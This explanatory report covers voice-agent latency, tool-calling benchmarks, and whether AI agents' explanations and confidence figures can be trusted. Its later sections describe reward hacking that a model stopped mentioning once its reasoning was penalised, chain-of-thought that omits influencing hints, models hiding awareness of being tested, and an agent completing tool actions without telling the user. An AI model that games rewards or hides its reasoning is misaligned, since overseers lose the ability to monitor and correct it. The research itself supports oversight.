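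The researchers built a text agent that chose its timing in the same way and compared it with one that always replied as soon as it could. Twenty-five people used each agent. Everyone discussed a career problem and a relationship problem, and spent at least ten minutes on each.

In both conversations, people found the agent with varied timing more human-like and the exchange smoother. In the career conversation, they also rated it higher for listening (5.74 against 5.05 out of 7) and for how caring and trustworthy it seemed (5.45 against 4.73). Those two differences were not significant in the relationship conversation. Trust in the agent's competence did not rise significantly in either conversation.

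The pauses may not fully explain the better results. The agent with varied timing also had instructions for what to write in each situation, such as guiding a distressed person through a breathing exercise. While it paused, it displayed messages such as "Assistant is reflecting quietly", whereas the other agent displayed only "Thinking..." or "Answering...". A fairer test would give both agents the same words and messages and change only the timing.

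Some people expected a machine to be faster than a person, so the pauses frustrated them, particularly when the reply did not seem worth waiting for.

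## How do designers shorten or cover the wait?

A simple voice agent finishes each step before it starts the next. It waits for the user to stop talking, processes the whole prompt, writes the reply and then speaks. Most methods for shortening the wait either overlap these steps or do some of the work in advance. If an answer still takes several seconds, the agent can say something in the meantime, but that does not make the answer arrive sooner.

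### Speaking before the reply is complete

Language models write faster than people talk, so an agent can start speaking while the model is still writing, a method called streaming. Suppose the airline's agent needs 120 tokens to explain the cello rules. At 80 tokens a second, the model takes 1.5 seconds to write them. If the program passes the first 15 tokens to the speech synthesiser straight away, the voice can start after 0.19 seconds of writing. The earlier example of a direct answer in 1.16 seconds assumes streaming. Without it, the passenger would wait nearly 2.5 seconds.

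The program has to choose where to cut the text into phrases for the voice to speak. If it cuts after "Your flight leaves at ten", the voice may fall as if the sentence were over, although the model goes on to write "past six". Using longer phrases makes the speech sound better but delays its start.

### Processing the prompt in advance

As a model processes its context, it computes numbers called keys and values for each token, which it uses when generating later tokens. These numbers depend only on the token and the text before it, so two prompts that begin with the same text have the same keys and values for that text. A server can store them in a key-value cache and reuse them.

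Suppose the airline's prompt is 3,000 tokens long, and processing it takes 300 of the 350 milliseconds (ms) before the first token. If the server has already processed the first 2,800 tokens, which hold the policy and the tool descriptions, the remaining 200 take 20 ms. The direct answer then starts after 0.88 seconds instead of 1.16.

Any change to the prompt makes the stored numbers useless from that point on, so the fixed policy should come first and the details of the call last. A designer who puts the passenger's name at the top loses almost the whole benefit.

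### Using a small model for part of the work

Small models generate tokens faster than large ones, so some agents send easy turns to a small model. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) suggests using a model such as Luna for frequent tasks like scheduling, and one such as GPT-6 Astra for complicated customer problems.

If the small model takes 0.5 seconds, the large one takes 3 seconds, and four turns in five are easy, the average wait falls from 3 seconds to 1. But it is hard to tell which turns are easy. "Can I move my flight to Friday?" sounds simple, although the answer depends on the fare rules. The passenger waits 3.5 seconds if the small model flags the question as too hard and passes it to the large one, and gets a quick but wrong answer if it doesn't.

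Speculative decoding avoids this risk by using both models for the same reply. The small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one run. A large model spends much of each run reading its parameters from memory, so checking a few tokens at once takes little longer than generating one. The speedup shrinks when the server is handling many users.

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the large model gives to a drafted token *x*, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the small model gave it. The program accepts the token with probability

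min(1, *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*))

At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from the tokens to which the large model assigns a higher probability than the small one does, in proportion to *p* − *q*.

Suppose the large model gives "refund" a probability of 0.6 and "voucher" 0.4, while the small model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The small model drafts "refund" 80% of the time, and the program accepts three-quarters of those drafts, or 60% of all cases. It replaces the rest, 20% of all cases, with "voucher". The small model drafts "voucher" in the remaining 20%, and the program always accepts it. The result is 60% "refund" and 40% "voucher", the same as from the large model alone, so the extra speed doesn't reduce accuracy.

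If the program accepts each drafted token with probability *a*, independently of the others, a draft of *k* tokens yields on average

(1 − *a*^(*k*+1))/(1 − *a*)

tokens per run of the large model. This count includes the one token that the large model always supplies itself, either as a replacement or at the end of a fully accepted draft. With *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 4, the average is about 3.4. If the small model needs a twentieth of the large model's time per token, generation becomes about 2.8 times as fast. In the earlier example, that would save only 0.12 seconds on the direct answer but 3.2 seconds on the answer with reasoning.

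### Three designs for a voice agent

ChatGPT's original voice mode used the usual chain of speech recogniser, LLM and speech synthesiser. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the mode's replies as slow and stilted, and says information could get lost between the models. For example, a transcript of "Fine, cancel it" does not show whether the speaker was relieved or furious.

Advanced Voice Mode, its successor, used a single model that took in speech and produced speech. This removed the handovers and preserved the speaker's tone. But the model still relied on a separate turn detector, so it was still affected by the detector's mistakes.

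Full-duplex models work without the detector. The French laboratory Kyutai released one called Moshi in 2024, and it became the open model that later ones built on. According to Research Watch's *Full-Duplex Speech-To-Speech Research Update* (2026), Moshi handles the user's speech and its own as two parallel streams. At each step it takes in a slice of the user's audio and generates a slice of its own, which can be silence, so it starts speaking when it predicts speech instead of silence. It also predicts its words before their sound, which helps keep the speech coherent.

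Kyutai reported that Moshi had a delay of about 200 ms in practice, close to the human average. Moshi was much weaker at everything else an airline would want. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an example of a system that could chat but could not call tools. A model that has to produce audio many times a second has little time to reason, and a frontier model that reasons for ten seconds is too slow for conversation.

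### A model that talks while another one works

GPT-Live, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, divides these jobs between two models. A full-duplex voice model decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. When a question needs a search or careful reasoning, the voice model passes the work to a frontier model in the background (GPT-5.5 at launch). If a passenger asks for a Friday flight with room for a cello, the voice model can say it is looking and ask how big the case is while the other model searches.

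OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 did substantially better than Advanced Voice Mode on GPQA, a test of expert-level science questions, and beat it at finding hard-to-locate information on the web.

Uberti and Malkani explain that OpenAI sends audio on its own path, separate from tool calls and other application work. A slow booking system, for example, can delay an answer about flight times without making the voice stutter. The server also opens a session with the background model when each conversation starts and has it process the initial context before anyone asks a question. It sends later requests to the same open session so that the model can reuse its cache. Uberti and Malkani warn that conversation can cover only a brief wait. OpenAI also limited the background model's reasoning and output length to get results sooner.

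Long calls create another problem, because the context keeps growing until it no longer fits the model's window. The system can compress the earlier conversation, but that takes time. It also changes the start of the context, which makes the cache useless. OpenAI therefore prepares a second copy of the voice model:

1. The original copy keeps talking while the system compresses the context.
2. The second copy processes the compressed version and catches up with the latest speech.
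3. Both copies run in parallel for a short time.
4. The system switches to the second copy once it is ready.

The user hears no gap, although any detail that the compression drops can no longer influence a reply.

OpenAI also shortened the start of each call. Before audio can flow, the user's device and the server have to agree on details such as encryption. WebRTC, the standard system for live audio on the internet, needs six round trips for this, each consisting of a message and a reply. OpenAI cut them to one by combining some of the exchanges and settling others in advance. If a round trip takes 100 ms, the call starts half a second earlier. This saves time only once per call, but a user who has just pressed a button notices the difference.

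The rest of ChatGPT, including the on-screen transcript and parts of the safety system, still works with separate messages, so a server has to divide the overlapping speech into turns while the conversation continues. The server treats the newest message as provisional because an "okay" may be the start of a new turn or just a sign of listening. Finalizing a message too early fragments the history, while waiting too long delays everything that depends on the transcript.

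### How quickly GPT-Live replies

OpenAI published no response times at the launch, so Agora, which sells network services for voice agents, measured them the next day (*OpenAI Didn’t Publish GPT-Live’s Latency. So We Measured It*, 2026). Its engineers played recorded speech to an iPhone through an artificial mouth, 30 times per condition. The old chain took about five seconds to reply. The table compares the two newer modes.

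| | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to first sound | about 1.3 s | about 1.1 s |
| Time within which 90% of replies began | 2.3 s | about 1.2 s |
| Added to the median when 10% of outgoing audio packets were lost | 2.4 s | 0.3 s |
| Time to fall silent when interrupted | about 0.9 s | about 1.4 s |
| Wrongly stopped for a cough or background voice, out of 60 | 22 | 1 |

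The median wait fell by only about 0.2 seconds, but the slowest replies arrived more than a second sooner. Dropping the turn detector should have this effect, since some of the longest waits occur when the detector misses the end of a turn. Agora could not separate the model's contribution from that of the network and the app.

GPT-Live takes half a second longer to stop when someone interrupts it, apparently because it first checks whether the interruption is meant for it. The delay is annoying in a quiet room but useful in a noisy place like an airport. In a noisy room where nobody was speaking to it, the model also answered background voices in 4 of 30 ten-second periods, a mistake the older modes never made.

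Agora took these measurements on one phone in one place during launch week, and it acknowledges a commercial interest in showing that networks matter. The 1.1 seconds is the time to the first sound, which may be only "let me check that". Agora did not measure the wait for the answer itself.

Customers have so far reported mainly on interruptions. Speak, which makes a language tutor, found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less often than turn-based systems. The figure appears in OpenAI's own announcement, but the improvement is plausible because language learners pause a lot.

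### Rival systems in late 2026

Other developers divide the work in the same way. Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live, released as a preview on 30 November 2026, places the user's speech and the model's speaking state on one timeline and sends slow tasks to a background model. Users can add conditions to a task or cancel it while it runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *千问发布全双工语音模型Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live* (2026). In tests where the user murmured agreement, the model continued its sentence 97% of the time.

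OpenAI released an improved version, GPT-Live-1.1, to developers ten days earlier. According to 凤凰网科技's *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026), it recognises letters and numbers more reliably, which helps with booking references. Developers choose the background model, so an airline can replace that model and keep the same voice.

Smaller open models follow the same pattern. *AmphionLive* (Wu, 2026) presents three, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, that decide every 80 ms whether to speak or give way. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 VoiceChat, with 12 billion parameters, also listens while it speaks.

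The DuplexCascade system keeps the chain of separate recogniser, LLM and synthesiser, but the parts exchange short pieces of speech and text throughout the conversation instead of waiting for complete turns. An engineer can still read what passes between the parts, which is harder with a single speech model.

### Spoken requests that need tools

Starting to speak quickly is of little use if the agent then does the wrong thing. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues tested speed and accuracy on 100 recordings of 12 people asking an agent to do things such as book a flight or change a payment account. The speakers hesitated, paused and corrected themselves as people normally do. Each request required at least one tool call and counted as correct only if the agent called exactly the right tools with the right inputs.

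The six systems were five speech-to-speech models and a chain built from OpenAI's Whisper recogniser, GPT-4o and a synthesiser. They did not include GPT-Live, which did not yet exist. The times in the table are averages in seconds from the end of the user's speech.

| | Fully correct | First tool call | First sound | The answer | Replies with filler | Turns interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
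| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 3.89 | 6.36 | 6.89 | 16.9% | 13.5% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 2.21 | 3.95 | 4.25 | 31.7% | 19.2% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 4.61 | 7.03 | 7.26 | 8.9% | 14.1% |
| Chain | 45% | 3.15 | 8.78 | 10.12 | 26.9% | 33.0% |
| Grok | 43% | 0.63 | 5.97 | 6.65 | 44.3% | 25.5% |
| Ultravox | 41% | 6.01 | 3.88 | 8.40 | 88.0% | 47.9% |

The tool calls make these waits much longer than the second or so that a simple reply takes. The tools were dummies that responded instantly, so a real booking system would add its own delay to every answer time.

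Gemini Live 3.1 was the fastest, but it gave no reply in 22 of the 100 tasks. In 86% of those cases, it had called at least one tool but didn't report back, so a passenger could have a new ticket without knowing it. The silences also make its average response time look shorter, because the average leaves out tasks with no reply. It answered every easy task but gave no reply to 47% of the hard ones, which would probably have taken it longest.

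The chain always replied, but took more than ten seconds on average. Lin and colleagues attribute the delay to running the three models in sequence and call the bottleneck "irreducible", which is too strong a conclusion from one chain. Streaming between the parts can remove some of the delay, and a different recogniser might remove more.

Newer systems do better at conversation, but there is less evidence that they complete more tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full Duplex Bench, the series this test belongs to, with large gains in turn-taking. Alibaba reports that Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live got 58% of the tasks in this version fully correct, slightly below the 60% GPT-Realtime got seven months earlier. A full-duplex design improves an agent's timing, but the agent can still make incorrect tool calls.

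### "Let me check that"

An agent can use a filler phrase to show the user that it has heard the question. This is appealing because long silences lowered every rating of the virtual characters that Maslych and colleagues tested.

Filler can lengthen the wait it is meant to cover. Ultravox used filler in 88% of its replies and made its first sound after 3.88 seconds, the earliest of the six systems. But it usually spoke before calling a tool, so its first tool call came after 6.01 seconds, the latest of the six, and its answer came after 8.40 seconds. An agent should start the tool call first and speak while the call runs.

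Ultravox also interrupted users in 47.9% of turns, often with these same phrases. In one recording, a passenger was still correcting the details of a flight search when Ultravox said, "I'll update your passport number right away." The passenger then had to deal with an irrelevant promise as well as the interruption. A filler phrase that commits the agent to nothing, such as "One moment", would have been less disruptive, but waiting for the passenger to finish would have avoided the problem.

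### Starting the work before the user has finished

An agent can also start working while the user is still talking. If a passenger says, "Is there anything to Boston on Friday, because my sister's getting married on Saturday", the agent has what it needs after "Friday". It can search during the rest of the sentence and have the flights ready when the passenger finishes.

Lin and colleagues describe two research systems. StreamRAG predicts search queries while the user is speaking, and SHANKS reasons silently and can call tools in the middle of a turn. The developers trained both systems on artificial data and did not release the models, so it is not known how well they work with real speakers.

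Commercial systems already call tools before the user finishes speaking. Grok did so in 41.6% of cases, Ultravox in 23.2% and GPT-Realtime in 10.8%. Yet Grok interrupted users about half as often as Ultravox, because it mostly worked without speaking. Users cannot hear an early tool call, so it does not disturb them as an early filler phrase does.

Acting before a speaker finishes is risky because people change their minds mid-sentence. One speaker asked for a flight to Rome on 1 June, then changed the destination to Milan and the date to 3 June. Gemini Live 3.1 called its tool 2.27 seconds before the speaker had finished and searched for Rome. The chain also searched for Rome, because its recogniser had finalised the transcript before the correction arrived. Only GPT-Realtime got both corrections right and confirmed them to the user. In another recording, with three requests and no corrections,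 Gemini finished correctly in 3.92 seconds, while GPT-Realtime took 9.20.

Across all the recordings with such corrections, GPT-Realtime completed 58.8% of tasks, Gemini Live 3.1 35.3%, Grok 29.4% and the chain 17.6%. There were only about twenty of these recordings, so one more success would raise a system's score by roughly five points. Even so, the gap between GPT-Realtime and the chain is too large to be explained by a few unlucky cases.

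Designers can let the agent start a search as soon as it has a good guess at the request, provided that it cancels the search or discards the results if the user changes the request. If the user switches from Rome to Milan, an early search for flights to Rome does no lasting harm, but an early booking could cost the passenger the fare. Any call that spends money or alters a record should therefore wait until the user has finished speaking and confirmed the details.

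## Can an agent explain its own answer?

A passenger cancels a basic-economy ticket 30 hours after buying it and asks the airline's agent for the money back. The airline refunds these tickets only within 24 hours of purchase, so the agent replies, "I'm sorry, I can't refund this ticket, but I can give you a voucher for £214." The passenger asks why.

The passenger may want to know where the rule comes from, what the agent did before it declined, why the language model wrote that reply, or how sure the agent is. An LLM agent can answer each of these questions fluently, but each answer needs different evidence.

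| What the passenger wants to know | A possible answer | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | "Our refund page allows 24 hours." | The passage that the search program retrieved |
| Steps | "I looked up your booking and checked when you bought the ticket." | The log of tool calls |
| Cause | "I declined because more than 24 hours had passed." | The program code, if code made the decision |
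| Confidence | "I'm 95% sure." | The agent's past accuracy on similar questions |

If the system kept records, it can accurately report which passage it gave the model and which tools it called. Those records don't show whether the model used the passage, and citations often fail to support the claims attached to them. When the model itself declines a request, the transcript cannot confirm its explanation of why. A confidence score means little until someone has checked many such scores against whether the answers were correct.

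### Recovering a readable record

In the older design, the agent could explain its answer faithfully. A rule compared the time since purchase with the limit, and the result selected a template: "We can't refund this ticket because you bought it more than 24 hours ago." The reason given in the template was the condition that had triggered it, and an engineer could confirm this in the log.

Designers can recover part of this by having ordinary software log each tool call. For the refund, the log might contain:

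1. Fetch booking: basic economy, £214, bought Tuesday at 18:10.
2. Search policy: refund page, current version.
3. Check refund: declined, 30 hours since purchase, limit 24 hours.
4. Offer voucher: £214.

The third entry matters most because, without it, the log would show that the model had received the purchase time and the policy, but not why it refused. The model might have misread the policy, or declined because the passenger sounded angry. If code makes the decision and returns the reason, the agent can repeat that reason truthfully. The safest design shows the reason in approved wording, because a model that answers "Why?" from the conversation alone can describe a check that never took place.

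A readable record of the dialogue state, stored separately from the model, can show how the agent understood the request. For example, an airline's agent could show a passenger "Action: cancel. Booking: Friday. Refund to: card" before it does anything.

A language model usually fills in this record, so the record can contain mistakes. It explains an action only if the code uses it. If the model writes "purchase time: 30 hours ago" in the record but decides from the full transcript, the record may have had no effect on the decision.

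### What would have changed the answer

The agent could also tell the passenger, "You would have received a refund if you had cancelled before 18:10 yesterday." This is a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a change in the facts that would have changed the outcome. In *Show Me How*, Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025) cite three purposes for such explanations: to show why a decision was made, to give people grounds to contest it and to show them how to reverse it. The agent's explanation shows why the refund was refused and tells a passenger with a receipt from 20 hours ago which fact to challenge, but it doesn't offer a way to reverse the decision, because the deadline has passed.

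In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a woman who had been refused a phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. It also held that showing how different personal data would have changed the result could be enough.

When code makes the decision, the program can find counterfactuals by rerunning the rule with different values. Bhattacharya and colleagues did something similar with a neural network that predicts the risk of heart disease. Their agent, built on GPT-4 Turbo, calls a tool to find changes to a patient's data that would lower the predicted risk. The tool finds these changes by running the neural network rather than relying on the language model to predict its output, and the language model then helps explain them.

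A counterfactual can accurately describe how the predictor behaves and still be bad advice. Algorithms that treat each factor separately might suggest less exercise for an overweight young patient, or intensive running for an 80-year-old with a heart condition. Bhattacharya and colleagues therefore recommend considering only factors the patient can change, and using rules to remove suggestions that make no medical sense.

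The airline can use the same idea to check a decision that the language model made itself. It can rerun the conversation with only the purchase time changed, to 20 hours ago. If the model still declines, the 24-hour limit probably did not decide the case. Because a model's replies vary, the airline should run both versions many times and compare how often the model declines.

### Planting a hint

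Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Acikgoz and colleagues describe this as transparently showing the intermediate logic, but the reasoning is also generated text and can leave out something that influenced the answer.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples with the options arranged so that the correct answer was always "(A)". The models became more likely to choose "(A)", and this and similar biases reduced accuracy by as much as 36%. The models justified their wrong answers with plausible arguments and almost never mentioned the pattern.

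Later studies turned this into a standard test:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks it's C."
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the number of switched answers that acknowledge the hint, divided by all the switched answers.

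In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested whether reasoning models acknowledge the hints they use to reach an answer. They reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports much higher rates for 12 models. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 answers that a hint had influenced. The table gives the rates for eight of the models.

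| Model | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% |

Newer models from the same family did better. But DeepSeek-R1's rate of acknowledging hints was 39% in one study and 74.8% in the other, so the rise since 2025 cannot all be due to better models. The result also depends on which hints are used and what counts as acknowledging one. In *Lie to Me*, a second judging method gave an average of 82.6% for the same models, 13 points above the main figure. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models within one study than for estimating how far to trust an explanation.

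The test also has limits. A model that is undecided between two answers may switch by chance, in which case there was no influence to mention. A model can also mention the hint but leave out something else that influenced its answer. Passing the test shows only that the model tends to mention the kind of influence the researchers planted.

An airline can test its agent's explanations by planting an influence that matters in its own work, such as a passenger's tone. It could take 200 past refund requests and write a second version of each in which the passenger sounds angrier. If the agent approves more refunds for the angrier versions but always explains that "the ticket qualifies", its explanations are unfaithful. The airline would also know what to fix, because tone should not affect a refund.

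### When training penalises the explanation

Developers want models to avoid reward hacking, or earning a high score in training without properly doing the task. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results. Penalising reasoning that openly describes such a shortcut seems an obvious remedy.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, hacking-related wording became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures are from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

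Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start of the run, and that the 26% rise applies to the shortcuts themselves. The figures then work out as follows:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

The number of shortcuts not mentioned in the model's output would have quadrupled, while the number mentioned fell by only about 10%. The 61% drop is much larger because it measures how often hacking-related words appeared, and a shortcut can be mentioned in fewer or milder words. A developer who tracked only those words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

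A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it. The second option still earns the reward for the shortcut, so training can favour it. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports this explanation. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures do not show how often Google's released models take shortcuts without mentioning them. Dragan and Popa present the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

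Written reasoning can also become less informative without any such penalty. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for it did not yet exist.

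### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers can check some explanations against the calculations inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces activations, which are long lists of numbers that hold the results of the computation so far. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent and how they affect the output.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time, used two paths at once to add 36 and 59. One estimated the sum and the other worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the 1. That is a valid way to get the correct answer, but the model had not used it. It had probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, while its own way of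 adding developed separately in training.

The model's explanations were accurate in other cases, such as when it had to find the square root of 0.64. It wrote that it had computed the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, and researchers could see it do so. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation that researchers found no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and chose intermediate steps that would lead to the suggested answer.

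Researchers get stronger evidence of what caused an answer by changing the model's activations. Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found the concept "Texas" active before it answered "Austin". When they replaced "Texas" with "California", the answer changed to "Sacramento", so the model was using the intermediate step and not just recalling a memorised answer.

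This kind of tracing is too slow for customer service. In 2025, understanding the results for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work, and the airline's prompt runs to thousands of words. The method also captured only a fraction of the computation.

Newer tools translate activations directly into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation *h* into a written description *z*, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone:

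*h* → *z* → *ĥ*

Training rewards the pair for making *ĥ* close to *h*, so the description has to contain information about the activation. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model had recognised it was being tested but had not said so. The researchers confirmed such findings with independent methods.

That confirmation is necessary because the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true or readable. A description could contain a false detail that happens to help the second model rebuild the activation.

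Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, offers a way to make the readout easier to check. Feng trained a model to write example texts that strongly activate a given direction *d*, a pattern in the activations that may correspond to a concept. Anyone can run the original model on such a text, record its activation *a* and calculate how closely the two align:

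cos(*d*, *a*) = (*d* · *a*) / (‖*d*‖ ‖*a*‖)

A value near 1 means the text produces the pattern, and a value near 0 means the two are unrelated. The examples activated 89% of a set of known features that Feng had kept out of training. A person still has to work out what the examples have in common, and can get this wrong even when the score is high.

Even an accurate readout of a model's activations does not show what caused its answer. Natural language autoencoders can reveal traits that a model has inferred about the user, such as gender or occupation. If the airline found "the passenger is a student" in the activations before a refusal, that inference may or may not have influenced the decision. To find out, the airline would have to change the trait and see whether the decision changed.

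Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, use a model's internal activity to look for unfaithful reasoning. Their program, VERITAS, describes in words how ideas emerge and pass between the model's layers at each token of its reasoning. A classifier trained on these descriptions flags where the written reasoning departs from the computation. Such a program could eventually help a designer spot suspect explanations, but it would not supply the true ones.

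Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on these tools, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. An airline that uses a commercial model normally cannot access the model's activations, so for now these methods are mostly available to the model's developer and to researchers who study open models.

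### How sure is it?

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right. For example, when a calibrated agent gives answers with 90% confidence, nine in ten of them are correct. The airline cannot check "I'm 95% sure" from a single refusal, so it has to compare many such statements with the correct answers. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 questions.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
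|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 510 | 85% | 10 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0 points |

A common summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each row. Here it is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 points. In the top row, a designer who believed the 95% figure would expect 30 wrong answers but get 90.

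A confidence figure can be well calibrated and still not be useful. This agent is right 78% of the time overall, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it attached "78%" to every answer, but the figure would not help users tell which answers were more likely to be wrong.

The training that makes a model helpful can worsen its calibration. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI compared the probabilities the model assigned to multiple-choice answers before and after that training. The calibration error rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. OpenAI measured the model's internal probabilities, which may not match a percentage the model writes in its reply, because the model generates that percentage as text.

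Newer models may be overconfident too. Four scored below zero when Kalai and colleagues announced penalties for wrong answers. These models either overestimated their chances of being right or answered despite low confidence.

One cause of misplaced confidence may be that a model treats a familiar topic as one it has information about. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to answer by default, unless a feature for "known entities" suppressed the refusal. The feature was active for the basketball player Michael Jordan, so the model answered questions about him, but it declined to answer about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When researchers switched on the features for a known answer, the model consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess. The same error can happen naturally when a model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. An airline's model might likewise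 have been trained on thousands of mentions of "basic economy" but never on the airline's own refund rule.

It is also often unclear what a confidence figure refers to. The refusal is right only if the agent understood the request, retrieved the current policy and applied it correctly. If the chances of these are 98%, 95% and 97%, and they are independent, the refusal has about a 90% chance of being right. When code applies the policy, almost all the remaining doubt is about whether the agent understood the request and retrieved the current policy. The agent can then help the passenger more by showing how it read the request and which policy it used than by quoting a percentage.

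If the airline still wants to show a figure, it can correct the model's estimate using past results. In the example above, it would replace "95%" with "85%". The correction holds only while the questions resemble those in the sample, and a new model, prompt or refund policy can make it wrong.

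## Do explanations help people judge an answer?

Explanations make people more willing to accept an agent's answer, whether it is right or wrong. Links to sources help people judge answers somewhat better than explanations do, but most people do not open them. Even a faithful explanation of why a passenger was refused a refund is useful only if it helps the passenger decide whether to accept or challenge the refusal.

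Appropriate reliance means accepting the agent's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A user can fail in either direction:

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is right | Appropriate | Under-reliance |
| Agent is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate |

An explanation can raise trust without improving decisions. Suppose an agent gives 1,000 answers, half of them wrong, and users accept 70% of them. After the designer adds explanations, users accept 85%, but they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

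| Invented figures | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 500 | 350 | 425 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 500 | 350 | 425 |
| Good decisions, out of 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

If 800 of the answers were right, the same change would raise the number of good decisions from 620 to 710, simply because most of the additional answers users accepted would be right. But users would also accept 170 wrong answers instead of 140. Designers therefore need to measure acceptance separately for right and wrong answers.

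### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested with 308 people whether explanations and sources help them judge an AI's answers. Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions that most people in a pilot test had got wrong, with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The explanations gave supporting facts and did not describe how the model had reached its answer.

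The first two rows of the table show how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last row recalculates the third row for an agent that is right nine times in ten, assuming people would accept its answers at the same rates.

| | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
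| Correct decisions, agent right 50% of the time | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Correct decisions, agent right 90% of the time | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. They also made people more confident when Theta was wrong (5.47 out of 7, compared with 4.92 when it gave neither explanations nor sources). Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

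People made the most correct decisions in the experiment when given sources alone. At these rates, however, giving both sources and explanations would be better once the agent is right more than about 57% of the time. The questions were unusually misleading, since people given neither accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The direction of the effects is therefore a better guide for designers than the exact percentages.

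Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts about half of South Americans in Brazil. People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting contradictions for the user, although an agent that can detect one should usually correct the reply before sending it.

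### Who checks the answer?

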